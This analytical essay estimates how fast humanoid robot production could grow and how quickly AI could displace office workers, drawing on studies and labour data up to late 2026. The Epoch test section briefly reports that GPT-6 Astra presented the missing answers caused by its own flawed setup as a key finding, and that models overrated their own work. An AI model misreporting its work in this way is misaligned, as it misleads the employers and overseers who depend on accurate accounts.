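If companies make N robots in the first year and multiply their output by g every year after that, the total after n years is

N(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1).

Starting from 100,000 robots a year, factories would take about 13 years to build a total of one billion if output doubled every year, 9 years if it tripled and 5 if it grew tenfold.

The real starting figure is lower, since companies will ship about 55,000 humanoids in 2026 if the fourth quarter is like the third. The table below starts from that number and leaves out the few made in earlier years.

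| Output each year compared with the year before | Total by the end of 2027 | Total reaches one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 165,000 | early 2040 |
| 3 times | 220,000 | mid-2035 |
| 4.65 times | 311,000 | early 2033 |
| 10 times | 605,000 | early 2031 |

The 4.65 is the yearly growth factor for American synthetic rubber output in the Second World War. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), by two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, compares six sudden increases in demand, and rubber grew fastest. American output of fighter planes multiplied by 2.8 a year, and that of tanks by 4.47. These industries grew under governments that could order car factories to switch production. Tenfold growth every year for five years would be more than twice as fast as any of them.

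At any of these rates, robots would replace few workers by the end of 2027. If each robot does the work of three people by working nights and weekends, the 605,000 robots in the last row would replace 1.8 million people, or about one worker in 2,000 worldwide. Replacing even 1 percent of workers by then would take nearly 12 million robots, and companies would have to make about 210 times as many in 2027 as in 2026. Lin's remark about 2027 is therefore very likely to be right for physical work, though a shortage of robots doesn't protect office workers.

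Estimates of how many humanoids companies ship differ, but the date when the total reaches a billion depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting number. Starting with twice as many would bring that date forward by one year if output doubles each year, and by less than four months if it grows tenfold each year. If half a billion robots were enough, the date would move by the same amount.

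A billion robots is only a rough target. If each did the work of three people, they could cover 3 billion jobs, which is more than all paid physical work. But some work has to be done at particular times, such as serving dinner in a restaurant, so many robots would be idle as much as people are. Some jobs also don't need a humanoid robot. A driverless taxi replaces its driver, and manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. If engineers can redesign enough jobs around simpler machines, robots could replace many people sooner than the table implies.

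### Factories, gearboxes and batteries

Growth rates like these require factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is about the fastest possible for a robot factory in China. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as 6 months. Even if robots became good enough tomorrow, output couldn't rise far above its present trend until these factories opened.

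Denain and Rivière used a plant where the American company Agility makes humanoid robots to estimate how many factories it would take to make 10 million robots a year. The plant covers 70,000 square feet and its target is 10,000 robots a year, which they cut by 40 percent because they thought it a little optimistic. At that output per square foot, 10 million robots a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. This is a lot of construction, but well within what the car industry has already done.

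A billion robots a year is much harder. Todd argued that industry could reach that rate within five years by converting existing factories, especially car factories. He compared the two industries by the material they process. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and if each weighs as much as 20 robots, the same tonnage would make 1.8 billion robots. But Denain and Rivière found that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, almost the same as their estimate of 0.09 for humanoids. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield only about 80 million robots a year.

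The real figure is probably somewhere between these estimates. A robot is much smaller than a car, so a mature factory should fit more of them into the same space than Agility's first one does. But a robot also has dozens of small, precise joints, which take time to assemble even though they weigh little. Converting all the car factories would also end car production. Floor space seems the better guide for the first few years, and Todd's figure looks more like an eventual limit.

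Precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb, would run out first. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In the fairly simple design that Denain and Rivière analysed, 6 are planetary reducers, the type that carries the load in joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. If humanoid production grew tenfold in 2027, it would already exceed that. Many of the jobs robots can't yet do need more dexterous hands, which could triple the number of reducers per robot.

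Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surges. Most other parts would not limit humanoid production at first. For example, making a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras.

At a billion robots a year, though, parts that are plentiful now would become scarce. If each robot had a 2 kilowatt-hour battery, a year's production would need all the batteries the world now makes in a year, including those for electric cars. Bulk metal would be much less of a problem. A billion robots of 70 kilograms each would weigh 70 million tonnes, and the world produces almost 2 billion tonnes of steel a year.

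Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They think that companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Forecasts that don't assume a surge are lower. TechNode reported a projection of 500,000 a year by 2030, and a June article in Fortune (2026) gave Omdia's forecast that yearly shipments of advanced robots could pass a million by the early 2030s.

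Suppose companies make 10 million humanoid robots in 2031. If annual output then doubles every year, the total number made will pass a billion in mid-2037. If output triples every year instead, the total will pass a billion in autumn 2035.

### Electricity and local opposition

Robots need electricity, but not much at first. If each draws 500 watts on average, 600,000 robots need 300 megawatts, less than one large power station produces. A billion would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's present electricity generation. If each robot also needed 500 watts of computing in a data centre, the share would rise to two sevenths. These wattages are guesses, but they suggest that electricity will limit the last few doublings far more than the first ones.

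AI itself is likely to meet this limit sooner, because data centres already need large amounts of power in particular places. Many local residents don't want them. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, Political Wire reported, citing CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B reported that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

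A local ban usually moves a data centre to another town rather than preventing it. But if enough towns refuse, companies have to build further from customers and power lines, which takes more time and money. Robot factories, mines and power stations might face similar resistance, especially from people who expect to lose their jobs to the robots.

This would slow some countries more than others. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the nonprofit Forethought discuss why authoritarian governments might be able to expand industry faster (*When will AI transform the physical world?*). One likely reason is that such a government can overrule a town that doesn't want a factory. China already makes more than 97 percent of humanoid robots, by TechNode's figures, and can build factories in a third of the time. Opposition in Ohio might therefore delay robot production there without doing much to slow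 it worldwide.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary human managers and workers would run the expansion. Lin forecasts that AI will be better than the best experts at almost everything, presumably including engineering and logistics. Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* that such AI would make physical production grow much faster, in three stages.

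In the first, AI directs human workers. For instance, an AI might watch through a camera on a worker's glasses and explain how to fit each part. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations would triple output, and that the number of manual workers would double. Together, these changes would multiply physical output by 12, which they round to a tenfold increase within a few years.

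The doubling of manual workers means that this stage creates physical jobs. Many would presumably go to people who had just lost office jobs, and who would need much less training with an AI explaining each step. These jobs may well be the "different occupation" that Lin expects people to move to briefly. The boom could also ease crowding in the trades, at least until the robots these people are building can do the work.

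In the second stage, robots replace the human workers too. Davidson and Hadshar think robots and the factories that make them could then double in number about once a year with current physical technology. The third stage, nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things to order, is much more speculative.

Suppose a robot works 7,000 hours a year, and building another takes 10,000 hours of robot work, including its share of the work on the factory, the mines and the power supply. If all robots, including the new ones, only build more robots, their number doubles in about a year. If the mines and power stations need more work, bringing the total to 30,000 hours, doubling takes about three years. Going from 10 million robots to a billion takes between six and seven doublings, or about 7 years in the first case and 20 in the second.

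Robots that spend all their time building robots don't replace workers in other jobs. If half of them work in hospitals and on building sites instead, the number of robots takes twice as long to double. Their owners must choose between replacing workers now and having more robots to replace them with later.

Doubling could also speed up as robots improve. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, the number of robots would grow from 10 million to a billion in about 4 years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits that natural resources would set. With weekly doubling, those limits would apply almost at once. After five weeks, a billion 70-kilogram robots would have become 32 billion, which together would weigh more than all the steel the world makes in a year.

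Well before that, the slowest steps would be ones that more robots can't speed up. Extra robots can dig a mine faster, but they can't shorten a two-year wait for a permit. New equipment also needs testing. Finding out whether a joint wears out after five years of normal use takes months, even if engineers run it day and night. Better AI could find ways around some of these delays, and a government in a hurry could waive permits, but the one-year estimate leaves little time to spare if either fails to happen.

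The table compares estimates of how fast robots will spread. The fastest comes from a commenter discussing Todd's post *How quickly could robots scale up?* on LessWrong.

| Estimate by | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | A surge in demand at the end of 2027, with humans in charge | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030 |
| Participant in Asterisk | A working prototype with all the abilities a human has | 100 million to a billion robots in total after 10 to 20 years |
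| Todd | Robots able to replace human physical labour | A billion a year within 5 years |
| LessWrong commenter | Superintelligent AI | A billion a year after about 1 year |

Much of the disagreement is about how much AI would speed things up. For the commenter's estimate to hold, AI would have to build factories, mines and suppliers in about the time it now takes to build one factory in China, which is very hard to believe. In his reply in the thread, Todd expected profit margins of 90 to 99 percent on the first robots, which would attract enormous investment, but he thought incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the Second World War.

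If AI reaches Lin's level in early 2028 and robots good enough for most physical work follow within a year or two, there could be a billion of these robots by the mid-2030s. That assumes AI speeds up production considerably and governments don't get in the way. With ordinary delays, the 2040s are more likely. Both dates fit Lin's forecast, because he gave no deadline for the end of physical work.

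Workers in rich countries would feel the effects sooner. About 160 million people in the United States have a job. If half of them do mainly physical work and each robot replaces three people, replacing them would take about 27 million robots. In the scenario where companies make 10 million humanoids in 2031 and double their output every year, the United States would have that many in 2034 if it bought a quarter of them. The world total would reach a billion about three years later. Pay could fall even before the robots arrive, since employers who can buy them within a year have little reason to offer raises.

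Ten years is still a long time for someone choosing a trade in 2026. An electrician who is 55 now will be 65 in 2036 and may well retire before a robot can replace her, but her 18-year-old apprentice will be only 28, with most of a working life ahead.

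## How quickly employers hand office work to AI

A shortage of robots protects manual workers, but employers can replace people who work at computers without buying any robots.

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), written early in the pandemic, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how many jobs this could affect. They used American survey data on what each occupation involves to rule out those whose workers, for example, typically work outdoors every day, operate machinery or hardly ever use email. The remaining occupations made up 37 percent of American jobs and 46 percent of wages. The share was lower in poorer countries, so a shortage of robots protects more of the workforce there.

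For AI, 37 percent is probably somewhat too high. It includes most teachers, and Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) note in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a paper from Anthropic, that AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom. But losing even a small part of these jobs would be enough for a crisis. Suppose mass unemployment means 10 percent of the American workforce, the peak of the Great Recession of 2007–2009. Unemployment is now about 4 percent, so another 10 million people would have to be out of work, about one in six of the 59 million whose jobs fit Dingel and Neiman's criteria.

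For mass unemployment in 2027 to be very unlikely, therefore, employers must be slow to replace office staff, or the people they lay off must soon find other work. Neither Free Press Journal nor IT Home reported that Lin addressed either condition. Some office workers could move into the trades, though the extra competition would lower pay there, so the remark about 2027 depends mostly on how fast employers replace staff.

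### From a capable model to a lost job

Suppose an insurance company tests an AI model that decides claims as well as its best claims handler. The handler's job also includes phoning claimants, noticing that a garage's invoices look odd, and knowing whom to ask about an unusual policy. If the AI gets stuck on any of these, a person has to step in. Researchers usually average the scores of an occupation's tasks, but *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) warns that two occupations with the same average can fare very differently when tasks form a chain or one task is a bottleneck.

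Somebody also has to check the AI's work. Say a claim takes a person an hour, checking the AI's decision takes 15 minutes, and the handler starts again whenever the AI is wrong. If it is wrong 40 percent of the time, a claim still takes 39 minutes of human work on average (15 + 0.4 × 60), so the company needs 65 percent of its handlers. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, a claim takes 18 minutes and the company needs 30 percent of them. Even if the AI were never wrong, the company would still need 25 percent of them to check its decisions. Those jobs disappear only when the company trusts the AI enough to stop checking, which could happen suddenly.

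The AI needs access to the policy database and things the staff know but never wrote down. The company's lawyers have to accept that the company will be liable if the AI wrongly refuses a claim, and managers have to decide who handles complaints. Massenkoff and McCrory give a real example of such a delay. A language model could in theory speed up the authorisation of drug refills, but they have not seen anyone use Claude for it. They suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human verification slow the spread of such uses.

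Price can also slow adoption. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models, is already too expensive to justify using for many tasks. Price will probably become less of an obstacle as cheaper models catch up.

Even when AI saves a lot of time, a company may keep its staff and produce more if customers want more of its product. If software becomes cheaper to write, customers may well want twice as much of it. But drivers won't have twice as many accidents when insurance claims become cheaper to process, so a claims handler is at greater risk of losing their job than a programmer whose productivity has risen by the same amount.

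### A test on real office work

Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded their output against the standards it applies to human work. In October 2026 the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

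Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI could replace 65 percent of the staff. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A manager who didn't look closely might have believed it, so checking takes time even when most of the work is good.

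Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November. Again, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem for any employer who hopes to save on checking by having AI check itself.

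AI passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch runs the test. By October, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, AI will always fail the ones that remain. The number of tasks Epoch removes each year would therefore be a better measure of how fast AI is taking over Epoch's work.

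Epoch's staff do unusually open-ended work, and AI did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, so a payroll department might be able to hand over much more of its work. But in April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects, which are complete pieces of ordinary paid work. Models have improved a lot since then.

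An MIT team led by Neil Thompson and Matthias Mertens examined thousands of real-world tasks and found that AI's ability to do them rose steadily, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026). Workers would have little warning if AI went from failing at most of their tasks to succeeding at them almost overnight. But even a steady rise can produce sudden layoffs if many employers decide at about the same time that they no longer need to check AI's work.

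### What happened when programmers got AI

Programming is probably the office job that AI has changed most. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that pays for AI coding tools without limiting their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and colleagues normally review it before merging it.)

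The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to allow for other trends at the company. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The gains were much larger in newer parts of the code and barely appeared in old ones.

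Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. The company cut the equivalent of the 15 minutes of checking in the insurance example, so far apparently without harm.

He and colleagues regard the company as an upper bound, because few employers are as keen on AI or pay for it as generously. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the study shows that a willing employer can reorganise much of its office work in less than a year.

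Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple calculation shows how the two percentages could both be correct. Suppose that writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and that design, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the time it used to, so the team can release 30 percent more software. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56 percent more unless AI also sped up the other work.

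### How many employers use AI

Most employers have done much less than that software company. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. These figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm could count as a user because one manager drafts emails with a chatbot.

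Gallup surveyed employees instead, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it daily. Even if every daily user had a job that fit Dingel and Neiman's criteria, more than half of the people in such jobs would not use AI every day.

AI has also had a limited effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, and that share was unchanged. Companies that have yet to earn anything from AI have less reason to reorganise around it. But the software company's developers needed months of practice before their output doubled, so low returns may partly reflect how recently many firms started using AI.

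IT Home gives a figure of 68 percent for the use of Claude on tasks that AI could in theory do alone. The figure comes from Massenkoff and McCrory's paper, where it means something else.

In an older rating of tasks by Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model by itself could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take additional software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that score 1 account for 68 percent of the observed use of Claude. "By itself" here means without additional software, and a person may still do half the work. The 68 percent is a share of Claude's use, not of jobs. If everyone used Claude only to draft letters, the figure could be 100 percent even if AI were hardly used for any other work.

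Massenkoff and McCrory's own measure, observed exposure, is more useful because it estimates how much of each job people already do with Claude at work, counting automated use in full and use that assists a person at half weight. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had zero coverage.

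The gap between 94 and 33 percent shows that adoption was well behind what AI could do in early 2026, but it overstates the lag because the measure leaves out work that people do with other companies' models. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) criticises measures built on one platform's data for this omission. Such measures can also miss AI inside specialised products and company systems.

Past estimates of this kind are also a reason for caution. Massenkoff and McCrory mention a prominent estimate that companies could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily. Employers had mostly kept the jobs in the US, even though many could have moved.

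### Will organisations slow AI down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its abilities will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. For example, they had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

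Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Factories took decades to adopt electricity. Power stations began selling it in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half by 1920, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power round the building. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Similarly, research shows that the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and taught people new skills.

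Others think AI will avoid most of this delay because it can fit into an existing job. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes AI that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to. Companies could run millions of copies of it. In *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the AI 2027 scenario, describes a virtual worker that browses the web, writes documents and comes back when the task is done. In the scenario, such systems automate the job of software engineers in early 2027. This expectation has been common at Anthropic for some time. Fortune (2024) reported on an essay in which Avital Balwit, the company's chief of staff, expected AI that could do anything to arrive soon.

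If AI works like this, the comparison with electricity is weak. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, but an office already has the computers, and its managers know how to give work to a new colleague. A company also has to train each new employee separately, but it could teach one AI how the office works and then copy that AI.

That would remove much of the delay, but some would remain however much the AI behaved like an employee. A hospital can't let an AI prescribe drugs until the law allows it, and a bank will want to know who pays if the AI sends money to the wrong account. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform the institutions that hold AI back, and they criticise bans on AI legal advice as protecting the status quo for its own sake. If governments follow their advice, office jobs could disappear sooner.

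Competition should shorten the delay further. An established insurer may take years to change its procedures, but a new one can start with AI and hardly any claims handlers, and charge less. The old company's handlers then lose their jobs even though their employer never learned to use AI well.

For these reasons, AI will probably spread through offices much faster than electric motors spread through factories. The table below shows how different speeds would affect jobs. It assumes that AI now does 5 percent of the work in Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent of jobs, and that its share follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, slow at first and then fast. It also assumes that jobs are lost in proportion to the work AI takes over, and that nobody who loses a job finds another. In factories, the ratio of electric power to other power grew by about 15 percent a year between 1899 and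 1920. At ten times that speed, the ratio of AI's work to people's work would roughly quadruple every year.

| Speed compared with electric motors | AI's share of this work after 1 year | After 3 years | Share of all jobs lost after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6% | 7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 times as fast | 7% | 16% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 10 times as fast | 18% | 78% | 5% | 27% |

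Unemployment would reach 10 percent if about 6 percent of jobs were lost, and even the fastest of these speeds would remove slightly fewer than that in the first year. The result depends a lot on how much of the work AI does at the start, which is a guess. If AI already does 10 percent of the work, the fastest speed would remove almost 8 percent of jobs in a year. Individual firms can also move faster than any speed in the table. At the software company, AI went from writing very few of the pull requests to writing about 90 percent. But that company kept people to direct and approve the work, and most employers have barely started handing work to AI.

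Lin is therefore probably right that mass unemployment won't arrive in 2027, though office workers will keep their jobs because employers are slow to hand work to AI, rather than because robots are scarce. That protection may not last long. In the bottom row, an accountant's job looks fairly safe at the end of 2027, but she and most of her colleagues would have lost their jobs by the end of 2029.

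## What employment figures and other forecasts show by late 2026

If employers replace office workers gradually, the first signs of Lin's sequence should appear well before mass unemployment. An insurer that needs fewer claims handlers can stop hiring them before it lays anyone off, so hiring in exposed jobs should weaken first. People who lose such jobs should then take longer to find work, change occupation more often, and keep their new jobs for less time. Unemployment would become very high only once the new jobs were disappearing too.

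Most of the useful data are American. They provide fairly good evidence that hiring has weakened and job searches have grown longer, little evidence of unusual movement between occupations, and almost none on how long the new jobs last.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

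Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown like the rest (89/110 is 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and the study found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

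The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Young people already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it for help. All of this is what one would expect to see at the start of Lin's sequence.

The affected workers are still a small part of the labour market. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the missing jobs would be little more than 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. The national share would probably be lower, because ADP's clients employ a larger share of their workers in exposed occupations than American firms in general.

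The shortfall has also grown more slowly than the headlines imply. On the study's current measure, it grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The study's first version reported 13 percent, and a later version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), reported 16 percent, but those figures were adjusted for events at individual firms and aren't directly comparable with the current one.

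Critics have mostly blamed interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve raised sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that higher rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August figures support this. Employment of young workers grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows the gap only to 17.8 points.

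Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. This could mean that something other than AI has made life harder for young graduates. But AI is best at the kind of work graduates do, so adjusting for education may also remove much of the effect of AI.

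There are two further reasons for caution. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although the gap had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, did find something similar in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They found a correlation between exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers, and thought the effect on total unemployment was slight. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but quite possibly by much less than 19 percent.

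The most direct evidence on the other side concerns new graduates. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using a monthly government survey of households. They found that recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

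Both studies can be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now waits tables doesn't appear in the exposed jobs in ADP's records, but she isn't unemployed. If she works part-time or at a small restaurant, she probably doesn't appear in the ADP sample at all. She changed her intended occupation before her career started, which is close to what Lin expects, but no survey of people who lose jobs would count her.

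### Longer searches

Unemployment can rise without any increase in layoffs if unemployed people take longer to find jobs. Suppose 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find one. Unemployment then settles at about 3.8 percent, which is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25). If only 20 percent find a job each month, it settles at about 4.8 percent.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary, Kaymak (2026) showed that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among young workers. Kaymak followed people into and out of unemployment and found that workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but weren't losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

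In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso separated people who almost always have a job from those who want steady work but lose it more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of unemployed people who found a job each month fell by 13 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second. In the Great Recession, the falls were 19 and 10 points, so the recent decline is more concentrated among people with stable careers. It is largest in AI-exposed occupations such as programming and financial analysis.

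However, most of the people who now search for longer come from other kinds of work. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) calculates how much each group contributed to the overall fall in job finding between July 2023 and March 2026. People with stable careers in exposed occupations accounted for at most a third, because few of the unemployed belong to that group. Less exposed workers, such as builders, accounted for about half, and AI is unlikely to be the reason they are finding it harder to get work.

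Borovičková and Macaluso still regard AI as the main reason the exposed group has done worse than the others. This is plausible, but their method can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that affected programmers and analysts after 2022, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology. They note that a similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading. That period also followed the dot-com crash.

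Better evidence comes from people who have lost exposed jobs. The investment bank Goldman Sachs found that people who lost such jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than others who lost their jobs, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger people about three weeks longer. Goldman considered these effects similar in size to those of earlier technologies. A month's delay is bad for the people concerned, but it is far less severe than the permanent unemployability Lin forecasts.

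Studies disagree even on this. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reported in early 2026 on research from Yale's Budget Lab, which found that people from highly exposed jobs were unemployed for about as long as before. Kaymak's result is newer and comes from tracking people as they found work, so it probably deserves more weight. Job searches have lengthened for many reasons, however. Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says* described research by Kaymak showing that graduates' advantage in finding work had been shrinking since about 2000, long before this software existed.

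### Changes of occupation

If AI were pushing large numbers of people out of their occupations, the mix of jobs should be changing unusually fast. The Yale Budget Lab has tracked this mix since late 2025. If clerks fall from 10 to 7 percent of workers and care workers rise from 10 to 13 percent, for example, then 3 percent of all workers are in a different occupation than they would have been under the old mix. The researchers compared the change since ChatGPT's release with the changes after computers and the internet arrived.

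Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was widely used. It found no visible connection between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which covers the same 33 months of data, described the labour market as broadly stable. The Budget Lab's tracker still showed no connection in mid-2026, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

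This is good evidence against a large wave of people changing occupation, but weaker evidence against the slump in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. If a software firm hires two experienced programmers instead of two beginners, the occupational mix doesn't change, and if it hires only one, it has just one fewer programmer than it would have had. Even the full shortfall among young workers, at little more than 1 percent of jobs, could be hard to distinguish from ordinary change.

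Denmark has more detailed records. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to government data on pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for people who had taken up AI chatbots and people who hadn't, and did the same for workplaces. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The result also held for early-career jobs and intensive users.

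People who adopted AI were somewhat more likely to change occupation than people who didn't. They moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few moved to affect average earnings. These moves look like promotions, whereas Lin expects people to move because their old work has disappeared.

The Danish study is the most careful of these but also the most out of date. It found that chatbots had spread widely without affecting pay. The two years it covers end in late 2024, before most employers had software that could do a task lasting several hours on its own, so it doesn't cover the effects of such software.

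There is almost no evidence on how long people stay in the jobs they move to. The closest is Goldman's finding that, among people who had lost exposed jobs, younger workers went through fewer temporary jobs than older ones before returning to full-time work. At least some older workers have therefore been moving from one short job to another, but people have always taken temporary work while looking for something better. No study has reported that people settled into a new occupation and then lost it to AI within a year or two.

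### The official figures for November 2026

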